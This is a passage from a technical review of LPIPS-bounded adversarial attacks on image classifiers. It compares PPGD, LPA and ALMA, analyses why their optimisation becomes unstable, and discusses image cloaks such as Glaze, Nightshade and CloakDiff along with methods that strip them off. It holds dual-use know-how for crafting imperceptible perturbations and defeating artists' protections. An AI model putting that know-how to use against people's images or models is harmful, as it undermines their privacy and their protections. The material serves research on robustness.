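In the self-bounded form, LPIPS is computed from the same activations that determine the label. For a ResNet-50, Laidlaw and colleagues use the outputs of its four main stages. After the last stage, the network only averages the activations over positions and computes the logits from the averages. A tight limit at that stage therefore makes it hard for the attacker to change the label. The attacker can still change the overall strength of the activations at each position, which normalisation removes from the distance, or find small changes in their proportions that strongly affect the logits.

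With AlexNet as a separate metric network, the attacker can look for changes that AlexNet barely registers but the target model treats as important. The comparison of projections on ImageNet-100 included both forms, with a perceptually trained ResNet-50 as the target. It kept the following accuracy, where lower values mean a stronger attack:

| Attack | LPIPS computed with | Bisection | Newton's method |
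|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | the target model | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| PPGD | AlexNet | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LPA | the target model | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| LPA | AlexNet | 4.2% | 2.4% |

The limits were 0.25 for the self-bounded attacks and 0.5 for the others, because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large as ResNet-50's.

LPA is very effective when LPIPS uses AlexNet's activations but much weaker when it uses the target's own. The target's training may partly explain the difference. Its accuracy of 2.4% matches that of the classifier the team trained on self-bounded attacks, so the target had probably learned to resist attacks under exactly this kind of limit. The two limits are also only roughly equivalent.

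Newton's method strengthens the two externally bounded attacks and weakens the two self-bounded ones. A plausible reason is that in a self-bounded attack, the fastest way to lower LPIPS is to restore the activations that the attack changed to fool the model. An externally bounded attack measures LPIPS with a separate network, so lowering it would undo less of the attack. Laidlaw and colleagues don't test this explanation.

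The external form is also better for comparing target models, because an AlexNet limit allows the same images for every target, whereas a self-bounded limit of 0.25 allows different images for each. An attacker who wants stealth has reason to prefer AlexNet too, since its distances matched perceptibility best in the human study.

### How close the attacks come to the best possible result

PPGD and LPA may fail in some cases because of how they search. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond $\ell_p$ Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) compares them with a general-purpose solver for constrained optimisation. The solver adjusts its step size by testing candidate steps, and it stops when the image is within the limit and further movement is expected to bring little improvement.

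The team had to adapt the solver in two ways. Requiring every colour value to stay between 0 and 1 creates hundreds of thousands of constraints, so they combined these into a single measure of violation. They also capped the margin loss at 0.01, because any positive margin means success and, without a cap, the solver keeps increasing the margin at the expense of meeting the LPIPS limit.

The target was one of the classifiers that Laidlaw's team had trained against AlexNet-limited attacks. With an LPIPS limit of 0.5 on ImageNet-100, the attack success rates were as follows, counting only images within the limit:

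| Method | Margin loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 38.5% | 25.5% |
| LPA | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| General solver | 100% | 93.6% |

These rates must include photographs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, because it labels only 75% of unaltered photographs correctly and LPA reaches 97%. If so, PPGD with the margin loss added only about 13 percentage points to the classifier's existing 25% error rate.

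PPGD did much better in Laidlaw's own test, with a success rate of 68.6% at the same limit. The choice of projection could explain some of the difference, given how much PPGD lost under bisection. LPA was clearly stronger in both tests, so a failed PPGD attack is weak evidence that the target is safe.

The solver's advantage over LPA is small and probably comes partly from a longer search. In the 2023 version of the work, which reports the same success rates, Liang and colleagues give the solver ten random starts of 40 iterations each and then up to 400 more iterations from the best start, whereas LPA takes 200 steps in total. On pixel norms, the solver was about ten times slower than a modern version of PGD.

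In their 2023 paper, Liang and colleagues also used the solver to look for the smallest LPIPS distance at which an altered version of each photograph fools the classifier. This distance was far below 0.5 for all 85 photographs tested, so they conclude that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable limit. This is a strong argument when the goal is to measure robustness. If every photograph has an altered version within the limit that fools the classifier, a perfect attack always succeeds, and any lower success rate is due to a weak search.

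The finding doesn't settle whether people can see the change at 0.5, but it is still useful for stealth. PPGD and LPA keep LPIPS within the limit but don't try to reduce it further. Their margin loss has no cap, so they keep increasing the model's confidence in the wrong label after the label has changed, which can use more LPIPS distance than the attack needs. A stealthy attacker could lower the limit until the attack starts to fail, or minimise LPIPS directly.

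### Strength at equal perceptibility

An attack that fools the model more often may simply be changing the picture more. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared success rates with the perceptibility that they had measured in their human study. In the table, attacks of similar perceptibility are next to each other:

| Attack and limit | Perceptibility | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 2/255 | 7% | 30.4% |
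| PPGD, 0.25 | 7% | 47.9% |
| L2, 2.4 | 8% | 40.6% |
| PPGD, 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| L2, 4.7 | 12% | 59.0% |
| LPA, 0.25 | 14% | 76.5% |
| PPGD, 1 | 25% | 91.8% |
| LPA, 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 39% | 55.7% |
| LPA, 1 | 45% | 100% |
| L2, 9.4 | 51% | 88.5% |

At every level of visibility, the perceptual attacks succeed more often than the pixel-norm attacks. The lead over L2 is moderate. LPA at 0.25 succeeds about 17 percentage points more often than L2 at 4.7, though the two are about equally visible. L-infinity is much further behind, and people noticed its changes at 8/255 more often than those of LPA at 0.5.

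In the table, LPA succeeds 30 points more often than PPGD at the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, but people also notice it three times as often. With a limit of 1, PPGD is about as visible as LPA at 0.5, and the gap in success falls to 7 points.

At the largest limit, PPGD reduced the accuracy of a perceptually trained classifier to 8.2%, and LPA reduced it to 0%, but people noticed a quarter of the PPGD changes and nearly half of the LPA changes. This limit was also probably much looser than the one used in training. The *perceptual advex* instructions for training ImageNet-100 classifiers set an LPIPS limit of 0.25, a quarter of the largest test limit.

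Another weakness of the ranking is that each attack faced a classifier trained to resist it, so a high success rate can reflect either a strong attack or a weak defence. The success rates also include photographs that the classifier misclassified before the attack. The L-infinity-trained classifier misclassified about 18% of unaltered photographs, the perceptually trained one about 24%, and the L2-trained one about 25%. These differences account for roughly 6 points of the perceptual attacks' lead over L-infinity at the lowest limits, where that lead is smallest, but none of their lead over L2.

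## Why the joint optimisation becomes unstable and what steadies it

A per-image attack changes only the image and keeps both networks frozen, so stability here refers to how the image changes between steps. Attackers who train a network to produce perturbations also have to keep that network's training stable. An attack is stable if later steps change the image less and less and a second run ends at a similar LPIPS distance. In an unstable attack, the image may swing back and forth across the decision boundary, stay stuck near the original, or drift until many pixel values reach 0 or 1.

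LPIPS can cause all of these problems, mostly for reasons that follow from its formula. Few researchers have measured them with LPIPS, and the most informative experiments use other distances.

### No usable gradient at the original image

Let $r=\phi(x')-\phi(x)$ be the difference between the normalised activations of the altered image and the original, and let $J$ again hold the activations' rates of change. The chain rule gives the gradients of the squared and unsquared forms of LPIPS:

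$$\nabla\|r\|_2^2 = 2J^\top r \qquad\qquad \nabla\|r\|_2 = \frac{J^\top r}{\|r\|_2}$$

At the original image, $r$ is zero, so the squared form of the penalty, which *GreedyPixel* (2025) also uses, has zero gradient. The penalty therefore has no influence on the first step, however large its weight.

At the original image, the gradient of the unsquared form is zero divided by zero, and no single value would fit. As the image approaches the original along some direction $v$, the gradient tends to $J^\top Jv/\|Jv\|_2$, and its sign reverses if the image approaches from the opposite side. The absolute value $|t|$ has the same kink at $t=0$.

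Suppose the metric network's activations change by 10 for each unit of change in one pixel. At a pixel change of 0.001, the squared penalty has a slope of 0.2 and the unsquared penalty has a slope of 10. At 0.0001, the squared penalty's slope falls to 0.02, while the unsquared penalty's slope is still 10. Suppose also that the adversarial loss improves by 5 per unit of change in that pixel and the penalty weight is 1. Under the squared penalty, the pixel changes until the slopes balance, at a change of 0.025. Under the unsquared penalty, the image stays at the original because the penalty's slope of 10 is greater than 5. Cutting the weight to 0.4 lowers that slope to 4, so the image moves until the adversarial loss levels off.

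The kink can also crash an attack. If a program computes the square root as a separate operation, it multiplies an infinite slope by zero, and the result, "not a number", spreads to the pixels. A penalty that is zero within the limit doesn't prevent this, because its zero slope is still multiplied by the infinite one.

A random start avoids the problem. The noise that Laidlaw and colleagues add at the start seems tiny, but over a 224-by-224 colour photograph it has an L2 norm of

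$$0.01\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 3.9$$

On ImageNet, Rony and colleagues fooled their three target models with a median L2 distance of 0.35. An attacker who wants the smallest change would therefore start with about ten times more noise than necessary and have to remove most of it. Rony and colleagues instead start at the original image and use only the adversarial gradient for the first step. With the squared form, this is enough because one adversarial step moves the image to where LPIPS has a nonzero gradient.

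### Gradients of different sizes

After the first step, the two gradients change at different rates. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the gradient of squared LPIPS is about $2J^\top J\delta$, so it doubles when the perturbation doubles. The gradient of the margin loss may stay roughly constant up to the decision boundary, and with $\kappa=0$ it then drops to zero.

In the cat photograph example, the objective was $0.01s^2+c(3-s)$ up to the boundary at $s=3$, and only the LPIPS term remains beyond it. Suppose $c$ is 0.6, ten times the value needed, and the step size is 1. From $s=2.95$, the next step takes the image to 3.49. The LPIPS gradient then pulls it back by about 2% per step, and after eight more steps it is at 2.97, where "cat" is the top prediction again. The next step takes it to 3.51. The image keeps cycling this way, and its LPIPS distance swings between about 0.09 and 0.12.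 Keeping the best successful image limits the damage, because the image passes close to the boundary on its way back.

One remedy is to set the step size by its effect on the distance. Rony and colleagues search for an initial step size that raises LPIPS by 0.001 on the first step. The corresponding increases are 0.1 for L2 and 0.00003 for $1-\text{SSIM}$. They recommend making this first increase about a tenth of the final distance the attacker expects. The step size stays constant until the image first fools the model, then decays exponentially to a hundredth of its initial value. The attack can therefore take large steps while searching for the decision boundary and smaller ones while reducing the distance.

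Another remedy is to normalise gradients. LPA normalises the combined gradient and measures its steps in LPIPS, so a spike in either term can't move the image far in one step. This controls the step length but not the balance between the two terms. Normalising each gradient separately before adding them changes that balance, but it also stops the LPIPS pull from weakening as the image approaches the original.

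Normalised steps don't shrink on their own, so LPA needs a schedule to shrink them. Attacks that keep only the sign of the gradient have the same problem at every pixel. If the best change to a colour value is 0.005 and each step is 2/255, or about 0.008, the change keeps alternating between 0 and 0.008. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that sign-gradient methods fail to converge even on some simple convex problems.

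### Gradients that oppose each other

Two gradients conflict when a small step that improves one term worsens the other. Some conflict is unavoidable in a stealthy attack. If the first step is $\delta=\eta g$, where $g$ is the direction that raises the adversarial loss fastest, the LPIPS gradient becomes about $2\eta J^\top Jg$. Its inner product with $g$ is

$$2\eta\, g^\top J^\top J g = 2\eta\,\|Jg\|_2^2$$

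This is never negative, so moving further along $g$ raises LPIPS unless the metric network doesn't respond to $g$. At the best compromise, the two weighted gradients cancel, so the image stops there. The conflict is harmful when they cancel before the image has crossed the decision boundary.

The conflict is most likely to be strong when the metric network and the target model share features, especially in a self-bounded attack, where they are the same network. The weakness of self-bounded LPA fits this explanation, but Laidlaw and colleagues didn't measure the angle between the gradients.

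Two recent papers studied gradient conflict, but without LPIPS in the objective. *DRIFT* (2026) attacks robot-control models that produce each action by removing noise over several steps. It places one printed-style patch in the image to disturb several of those steps at once. Adding up the gradients gave a success rate of 92% with three targeted steps, but with ten, the gradients partly cancelled and the rate fell to 14.9%. Applying PCGrad, a multi-task learning method that removes the part of each gradient that opposes another, raised success to 100% for three steps but only to 30.9% for ten.

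Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense*, tested a similar projection on a problem much closer to stealth. Their method, GRASP, adds perturbations to photographs of faces so that deepfake models produce visibly damaged results. One loss rewards the damage. Two others keep the photograph looking the same, one based on SSIM and one on the picture's coarse structure. When two gradients $a$ and $b$ conflict, GRASP replaces $a$ with

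$$a-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|_2^2}\,b$$

and changes $b$ in the same way. On the StarGAN model, the results were as follows, with LPIPS used only as a score:

| Objective | Photographs protected | Mean change in deepfake output | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 100% | 0.504 | 0.031 |
| Damage and SSIM | 100% | 0.455 | 0.018 |
| All three losses, added up | 24.8% | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| All three, with projection | 100% | 0.465 | 0.008 |

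Li and colleagues attribute the drop in protection rate, to 24.8%, to gradient conflict and credit the projection with the recovery. But LPIPS also rose fourfold with the projection, so part of the recovery comes from a larger perturbation. A photograph counts as protected if the deepfake output changes by more than 0.05. Summing the losses gave an average change of 0.040, so a slightly stronger attack might have protected many more photographs.

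A mismatch in scale could also explain the fall, because the coarse-structure loss sums absolute differences over the whole image and could outweigh the other losses. The version with projection also normalises each gradient and uses tuned weights, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of projection.

The projection may in fact do less than it seems to. Take two conflicting gradients of length one, with $a\cdot b=-k$. Projecting both and adding them gives

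$$(a+kb)+(b+ka)=(1+k)(a+b)$$

With equal weights, this points in the same direction as the plain sum but is longer. The direction does change when the weights are unequal. For $k=0.6$, projection turns weights of 10 and 1 into effective weights of 10.6 and 7. Projecting both gradients is then another way of choosing the penalty weight, which an attacker could have set directly.

### Steep and flat directions

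LPIPS rises much faster for some pixel changes than for others, partly because it normalises activation vectors. A sideways change of 0.001 rotates a vector of length 5 by 0.0002 radians, but rotates a vector of length 0.005 by about 0.2 radians, which makes the squared distance about a million times larger. Positions where the metric network barely responds can therefore have very steep gradients.

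The earlier two-pixel case shows how this limits the step size. There, $J^\top J$ was a diagonal matrix $M$ with entries 100 and 1, and the adversarial gradient $g$ was (1, 1). With a weighted penalty, the attacker maximises

$$g^\top\delta-\lambda\,\delta^\top M\delta$$

The gradient is $g-2\lambda M\delta$. Setting it to zero with $\lambda=1$ gives the best perturbation, (0.005, 0.5). Each gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error in the two pixels by

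$$1-200\eta \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-2\eta$$

An error shrinks only if its factor is between −1 and 1, so any step above 0.01 makes the first pixel diverge:

| Step size | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | settles in one step | error shrinks by 1% per step |
| 0.0099 | overshoots each time, error shrinks by 2% | error shrinks by 2% |
| 0.012 | overshoots each time, error grows by 40% | error shrinks by 2.4% |

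At a step size of 0.012, the first pixel's error exceeds the whole range from 0 to 1 after 16 steps, unless clipping stops it. At 0.005, the second pixel needs 459 steps to come within 1% of its best value, and even the best fixed step size, 0.0099, takes about 230 steps. The first pixel's steep loss limits the safe step size, so the second pixel, whose loss is flatter, needs hundreds of steps. The ratio of 100 is only an illustration and could be far higher for a real photograph.

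Raising $\lambda$ to 10 cuts the largest stable step to 0.001. If the attacker keeps the step at 0.005, which was ideal for the first pixel before, that pixel's error is now multiplied by −9 at every step. LPA raises $\lambda$ tenfold between rounds but avoids this growth in error because its step length doesn't depend on the gradient's size. Weighting the adversarial loss with $c$ is also safer, because a larger $c$ pushes the image harder without changing the largest stable step, as long as the margin loss is nearly linear.

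The exact fix is to multiply the gradient by the inverse of $M$, which makes both pixels converge in one step. PPGD approximates this for real images but requires many extra passes through the metric network.

Adaptive optimisers need less computation. RMSProp keeps a running average of each pixel's squared gradient and divides the gradient by the square root of that average. In the example, with a step size of 0.012, the first pixel still overshoots, but the divisor grows with its gradients. The swings stop growing at about 0.006 on either side of the best value, and a decaying step size can then shrink them. Rony and colleagues combine RMSProp with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next. They start the running average at 1 instead of the usual 0, because dividing by a very small average would make the first step huge.

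### The switch at the limit

LPA's penalty is zero within the LPIPS limit, so its gradient switches on and off as the image crosses the limit. In the two-pixel case with $\lambda=10$, the objective has a slope of about 1 per unit of LPIPS just inside the limit and about −9 just outside. Plain gradient steps would move the image slightly over the limit and then move it back about nine times as far.

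LPA normalises its steps, so the outward and inward moves have equal length. The image therefore stays near the limit and gets closer to it as the steps shrink. The last step is a tenth of the limit, so the image can finish as much as a tenth over it, and the final projection corrects this.

Squaring the excess over the limit would remove the switch, since the penalty's slope would then start at zero. But the penalty would be too weak near the limit to stop the image there, and in the same example the image would settle 0.05 beyond the limit.

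### Changing the weight during the attack

ALMA, the attack by Rony and colleagues, adjusts the weight on the adversarial term at every step. The augmented Lagrangian method it is based on updates the weight only after the image has nearly stopped changing, which Rony and colleagues found too slow for attacks. But updating at every step made the weight spike, and each spike increased the perturbation because the adversarial term briefly dominated.

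Smoothing keeps 90% of the weight's old value and adds 10% of the new estimate. If the estimate jumps from 1 to 100 for a single step, the weight rises only to 10.9. In a test on one handwritten digit with L2 as the distance, smoothing lowered the final L2 from 2.13 to 1.71. The test measures the instability directly, but only for one image and without LPIPS.

They also ran the whole attack with LPIPS, using AlexNet, on three models for each dataset. The table gives the geometric mean of the models' median distances:

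| Attack | LPIPS on CIFAR-10 | LPIPS on ImageNet | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner with LPIPS | 0.0047 | 0.0207 | 6,655 and 4,944 |
| LPA with a search for the smallest limit | 0.0539 | 0.0579 | 1,108 and 1,201 |
| ALMA, 100 steps | 0.0247 | 0.0159 | 100 |
| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 0.0060 | 0.0113 | 1,000 |

On ImageNet, ALMA reached a smaller distance than the Carlini-Wagner attack with a fifth of the backward passes. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack found slightly smaller distances, mainly because it did much better on the two defended models. A steadier weight therefore saves a lot of computation but doesn't always find the closest image. These results also don't separate the contributions of the smoothing, the step schedule and RMSProp.

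LPA's distances on the three CIFAR-10 models were 0.048, 0.051 and 0.064, although only two of the models had a defence. The other attacks' distances varied much more between models in relative terms. Something in LPA's search, possibly its noisy start, may keep it from reaching smaller distances.

### The Perceptual Distortion Reduction framework

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*, also change the weight at every step, and they say explicitly that ordinary optimisers struggle with the combined objective. Their perceptual term is SSIM, and they use LPIPS only to score the finished images. The attack maximises

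$$L_{\text{mis}}+\lambda_k\left(\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')-T\right)$$

where $L_{\text{mis}}$ is the adversarial loss and $T$ is the desired similarity. After each step, the weight changes by

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k-\alpha\left(\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')-T\right)$$

with $\alpha$ as the weight's own step size. If the image becomes less similar to the original than $T$, the weight rises. If the image is more similar than necessary, the weight falls and the attack concentrates on fooling the model. Unlike LPA, this method has no switch at the limit. Yang and colleagues removed it partly because it stops rewarding better-looking images once they meet the limit.

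They applied the framework to attacks that compute an image on one or more source models and then use it to fool other models. MI-FGSM takes sign steps with momentum. DIM also transforms the image at random before computing each gradient, and TI-DIM additionally smooths the gradients across neighbouring pixels. Yang and colleagues ran MI-FGSM on three source models together, and DIM and TI-DIM on one. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the versions with similar success compare as follows:

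| Attack | Success on MobileNet-v2, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, 8/255 | 81%, 81%, 80% | 0.872 | 0.255 |
| with the framework, $T=0.98$ | 80%, 82%, 84% | 0.974 | 0.228 |
| DIM, 8/255 | 82%, 87%, 91% | 0.794 | 0.265 |
| with the framework, $T=0.96$ | 84%, 94%, 96% | 0.957 | 0.177 |
| TI-DIM, 8/255 | 74%, 89%, 85% | 0.876 | 0.213 |
| with the framework, $T=0.96$ | 78%, 93%, 91% | 0.958 | 0.169 |

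For MI-FGSM, the framework cut $1-\text{SSIM}$ to a fifth but lowered LPIPS by only a tenth. LPIPS fell more for the other two attacks, by about 33% and 21%. Part of the improvement in SSIM therefore comes from optimising the same measure used to score the result.

The adaptive weight seems to steer the image to the target similarity $T$. With $T$ at 0.92 or 0.96, the average SSIM ended within 0.003 of the target for all three attacks. But with $T$ at 0.999, it reached only 0.975 to 0.984.

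Yang and colleagues report that gradient descent hardly converged on this objective, with or without momentum, so they used Adam. This optimiser combines momentum with a division like that of RMSProp:

$$x'\leftarrow x'-\alpha'\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon'}$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the gradients, and $v$ is a running average of their squares, called the second moment. The step size is $\alpha'$, and $\epsilon'$ prevents division by zero. In the journal version, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) again report that momentum converges poorly and use the second moment to fix it.

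The 2021 ablation compared Adam with momentum on MI-FGSM, with MobileNet-v2 as the target. The results appear only as a plot of attack success against SSIM, in which Adam is clearly better. Both optimisers used a step size of 0.01, which makes the comparison less fair than it looks. Adam moves each value by roughly 0.01 whatever the size of the gradient, whereas momentum multiplies the gradient by 0.01, and a large $\lambda$ makes the gradient large. The fixed weights in another of the paper's tests ranged from 400 to 9,999. The momentum version may therefore have done worse because its step was far too large or too small.

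Momentum can work well on this kind of problem. In the two-pixel example, a step size of 0.0165 with 67% of each step carried over eventually shrinks both errors by about 18% per step, compared with 2% for plain gradient descent at its best step size. Choosing these settings requires knowing how steep the objective is in each direction. Adam needs less tuning because it adapts its step sizes to the gradients.

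Yang and colleagues also compared the adaptive weight with eight fixed ones. The fixed weights gave better images than leaving out SSIM, but worse ones than the adaptive weight. They attribute this to photographs lying at different distances from the decision boundary, which agrees with the earlier evidence that the best weight varies widely between images.

### Alternating between the two goals

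An attacker can alternate between the two gradients instead of adding them. PerC-AL, a 2020 attack by Zhao, Liu and Larson, takes a step to fool the model while the label is still correct and a step to reduce the visible change once the label is wrong. Alternating keeps the gradients from cancelling and removes the need to choose a penalty weight. The image still moves back and forth across the boundary, so the steps have to shrink. Alternating also doesn't correct for some directions being steeper than others.

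PerC-AL measures visible change with CIEDE2000, a formula for perceived colour difference. According to the 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, this lets an attacker make larger changes that people still don't notice. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) compared PerC-AL with the Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet, giving each 1,000 steps. PerC-AL had a colour distance of 90.6, compared with 152.5 for Carlini-Wagner, and a success rate of 98.8%, compared with 99.3%. The Carlini-Wagner attack normally minimises L2, so PerC-AL's smaller colour distance may come more from the colour formula than from the alternation.

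Rony and colleagues also put the colour formula into the Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes the comparison fairer. On ImageNet, the median colour distance was 3.42 for PerC-AL and 1.39 for this weighted attack. But they found errors in PerC-AL's code for the colour formula that gave wrong distances and gradients, so its poor result is weak evidence about alternation. *Human Imperceptible Attacks and Applications to Improve Fairness* (2021) combines both goals in a single step and reports smaller perceptual distances than PerC-AL, LPA and PPGD. None of these comparisons tests alternation with LPIPS as the distance to reduce.

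### Whether LPIPS can steady an attack

A penalty can also limit how far a perturbation grows. In the two-pixel case without a penalty, every step adds $\eta g$ to the perturbation, which stops growing only when the pixel values reach 0 or 1. With the penalty and a small enough step, the perturbation settles at (0.005, 0.5).

L2 does this better. Its matrix $M$ is the identity, so both pixels settle at the same rate. LPIPS constrains the second pixel only weakly, so that pixel can move a hundred times as far as the first. The pull of squared L2 also grows steadily with distance. The unweighted squared form of LPIPS over five layers can't exceed 10, so its pull can't keep growing like this.

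An attacker could add ten times the squared L2 norm to the LPIPS penalty, which would change the entries of $M$ from 100 and 1 to 110 and 11. With the best fixed step size, both pixels would then come within 1% of their best values in about 23 steps instead of 230. However, the attack would no longer minimise LPIPS alone, and the L2 term would discourage slight warps that change many pixel values but are hard to see.

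Tests by Li and colleagues suggest that perceptual terms don't always stop the drift. When they ran GRASP for more than 20 steps, protection no longer improved, but the photographs kept getting worse, even though two of the three losses were meant to preserve them. GRASP normalises its gradients and uses a fixed step size, so its steps don't shrink as the image nears a good compromise. Li and colleagues therefore stop the attack after 20 steps.

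## LPIPS in image cloaks and trained attack networks

GRASP alters photographs to protect the people in them. Researchers call a perturbation a cloak when owners add it to their own images to keep others from exploiting those images with a model. The owner is the attacker in this setting, and the target model belongs to whoever wants to exploit the image. Stealth matters a great deal because the owner publishes the cloaked picture.

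Papers on cloaks either include LPIPS in the loss or compute it only on the finished images. The two uses are easy to confuse because both put an LPIPS figure in the results. When LPIPS is in the loss, its gradient influences the image during the search, so a low final distance mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. If researchers only compute LPIPS afterwards, it doesn't constrain the search, but a low figure is better evidence that the changes are hard to see because the attack could not exploit the metric's weaknesses.

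### Glaze moves an artwork towards another style

A text-to-image model can learn to imitate an artist if someone fine-tunes it on a few dozen of the artist's pictures. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) presents a free program that cloaks artworks against this. For each picture, Glaze works as follows:

1. Pick a target style at random from those moderately far from the artist's own, as measured by the features of an image encoder.
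2. Have Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, redraw the picture in that style with the same subject.
3. Search for a perturbation that gives the original picture nearly the same features as the redrawn one.

With $F$ for the image encoder and $x_T$ for the redrawn picture, the search solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|F(x+\delta)-F(x_T)\|_2^2+\lambda\max\left(0,\;d(x,x+\delta)-\varepsilon\right)$$

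Shan and colleagues include LPIPS in the loss through the same hinge penalty that LPA uses. They set the LPIPS limit $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 and run the Adam optimiser for 500 steps, which takes about 1.2 minutes on a graphics card. They give no value for the penalty weight $\lambda$ in their description of the configuration.

If the penalty weight $\lambda$ is too small, the picture can exceed the LPIPS limit. Suppose that moving a picture by $s$ in the best direction gives a feature distance of $(10-s)^2$ and an LPIPS of $0.01s^2$. The picture reaches the limit of 0.05 at $s\approx 2.24$. At that point, feature distance falls by about 15.5 per unit of $s$ and LPIPS rises by about 0.045, so $\lambda$ must be above roughly 350 to stop the picture at the limit. With $\lambda=100$, the picture settles at $s=5$, where LPIPS is 0.25, five times the limit. LPA deals with this by raising the weight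 between rounds and projecting at the end, but the published description of Glaze includes neither step.

The search for a cloak also has no natural stopping point. An attack on a classifier can stop when the label changes, but a text-to-image model's output changes gradually with the features, so a larger feature shift generally gives more protection. The search therefore tends to use all the LPIPS distance allowed.

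*Nightshade* (2023) uses the same penalty, with a limit of 0.07, to make poisoned training images, such as pictures of dogs whose features resemble those of cats.

### What the artists rated

To choose the limit, Shan and colleagues showed 1,156 artists three pairs of original and cloaked artworks each and asked whether they would be willing to post the cloaked version on their own website. At a limit of 0.05, more than 92% were willing or very willing. A stricter limit of 0.03 raised this only to 94.3%. At 0.2, where the team calls the cloak clearly visible, 32.8% were still willing.

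These ratings measure whether artists tolerated the cloaks, so they don't test the paper's claim that the cloaks are unnoticeable to the human eye. An artist who saw the cloak and accepted it gave the same answer as one who saw nothing. Many probably did accept visible changes, since more than 80% said they already used watermarks or reduced the resolution of their online pictures. One artist said they would give up some image quality for protection.

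Comparing Glaze's limit of 0.05 with Laidlaw's human study doesn't settle the matter either. If Glaze used the squared form of LPIPS without fitted weights, the limit would equal about 0.22 on Laidlaw's scale, slightly below the weakest perceptual attacks in that study. If it used fitted weights, the limit can't be converted to that scale.

Artists also rated the protection itself. They compared a model's imitations with the artist's real work and judged whether the cloak had prevented the mimicry. *Glaze* supplements this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which checked whether the imitations had moved to another genre:

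| LPIPS limit | Artists who rated the protection successful | Imitations in another genre |
|---|---|---|
| No cloak | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 98.5% |

Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.2 gained less than three percentage points, while the share of artists willing to post the result fell by about 60 points. On these figures, the smaller limit is clearly better.

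The choice of target features mattered far more than the LPIPS limit. Shan and colleagues adapted Fawkes, an older cloak against face recognition, to use the same image encoder and LPIPS limit as Glaze. Only 41.0% of artists rated its protection successful. Fawkes moves an image's features towards those of a random picture by another artist, which uses up the allowed LPIPS distance on changes to subject and layout. Glaze's target is a redrawn picture with the same subject, so it differs from the original mainly in style.

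### Whether the protection lasts

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze against people who try to remove the cloak. Adding noise or JPEG compression to the pictures before training left the artists' rating of the protection above 87%. Cleaning up the imitations with a denoiser or an upscaler, which enlarges a picture and fills in detail, left it above 85%. Artists also counted the protection as successful if the imitation was just poor quality.

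In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion with a slightly different procedure. They added Gaussian noise to the cloaked pictures and ran them through Stable Diffusion's upscaler before fine-tuning the model on them. They had noticed that this upscaler magnifies JPEG artefacts but was trained to remove Gaussian noise.

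The study tested three protection tools, Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on ten artists, with each tool at its strongest settings. Five people compared each imitation based on cloaked art with one based on unprotected art. If the cloak had no effect, they would prefer each kind about half the time. For all three tools, the median preference for imitations based on the noised and upscaled art was above 40%.

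Glaze was weak even when no one tried to remove it. When a standard Hugging Face script was used for fine-tuning, people preferred 30% of the imitations from cloaked art. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze results imply at most 10%, and they attribute the gap to small differences between the scripts. Their judges were online workers, not artists, which could explain some of the disagreement. They argue that laypeople's opinions still matter because laypeople buy art.

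After the study, Glaze's developers released version 2.0, which the same methods defeated, and then version 2.1, which targets these methods specifically. But a new version can't protect pictures that other people have already downloaded, and Hönig and colleagues expect later attacks to adapt to it.

This is consistent with Glaze's LPIPS results. Glaze's objective rewards shifting an image's features in one encoder while keeping the visible change small. It has no term for surviving noise, upscaling or a different training script, so a cloak can meet its LPIPS limit and still be easy to remove.

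Other tools learn what the cloaks look like. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes one called LightShed. Because the protection tools are public, an attacker can cloak many pictures, train a network to extract the perturbation from pairs of original and cloaked pictures, and subtract the network's estimate from someone else's artwork. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) applies LightShed to Glaze and Nightshade, where the tool also gives each picture a confidence score for the presence of a cloak.

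### Hiding private details from vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about an image, so someone could use one to infer people's income, occupation or marital status from their online photographs. A cloak meant to prevent this has to work for questions that the photo's owner can't foresee. Two recent cloaks have reported LPIPS scores, but neither uses LPIPS to create the perturbation.

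*Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CloakDiff, which edits a photograph with a diffusion model, a model that builds an image by removing noise in steps. Three losses guide the edit. The first moves the picture's CLIP features towards those of an unrelated image, and the second disturbs the links between image regions and words. The third preserves the picture's structure by keeping the diffusion model's self-attention maps, which record how image regions relate to one another, close to those of the original. This third loss has the role that LPIPS has in Glaze.

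A second network then hides the original photograph inside the altered one so that the owner can recover it. The paper doesn't state the loss used to train this network, so only the edit is certain not to use LPIPS.

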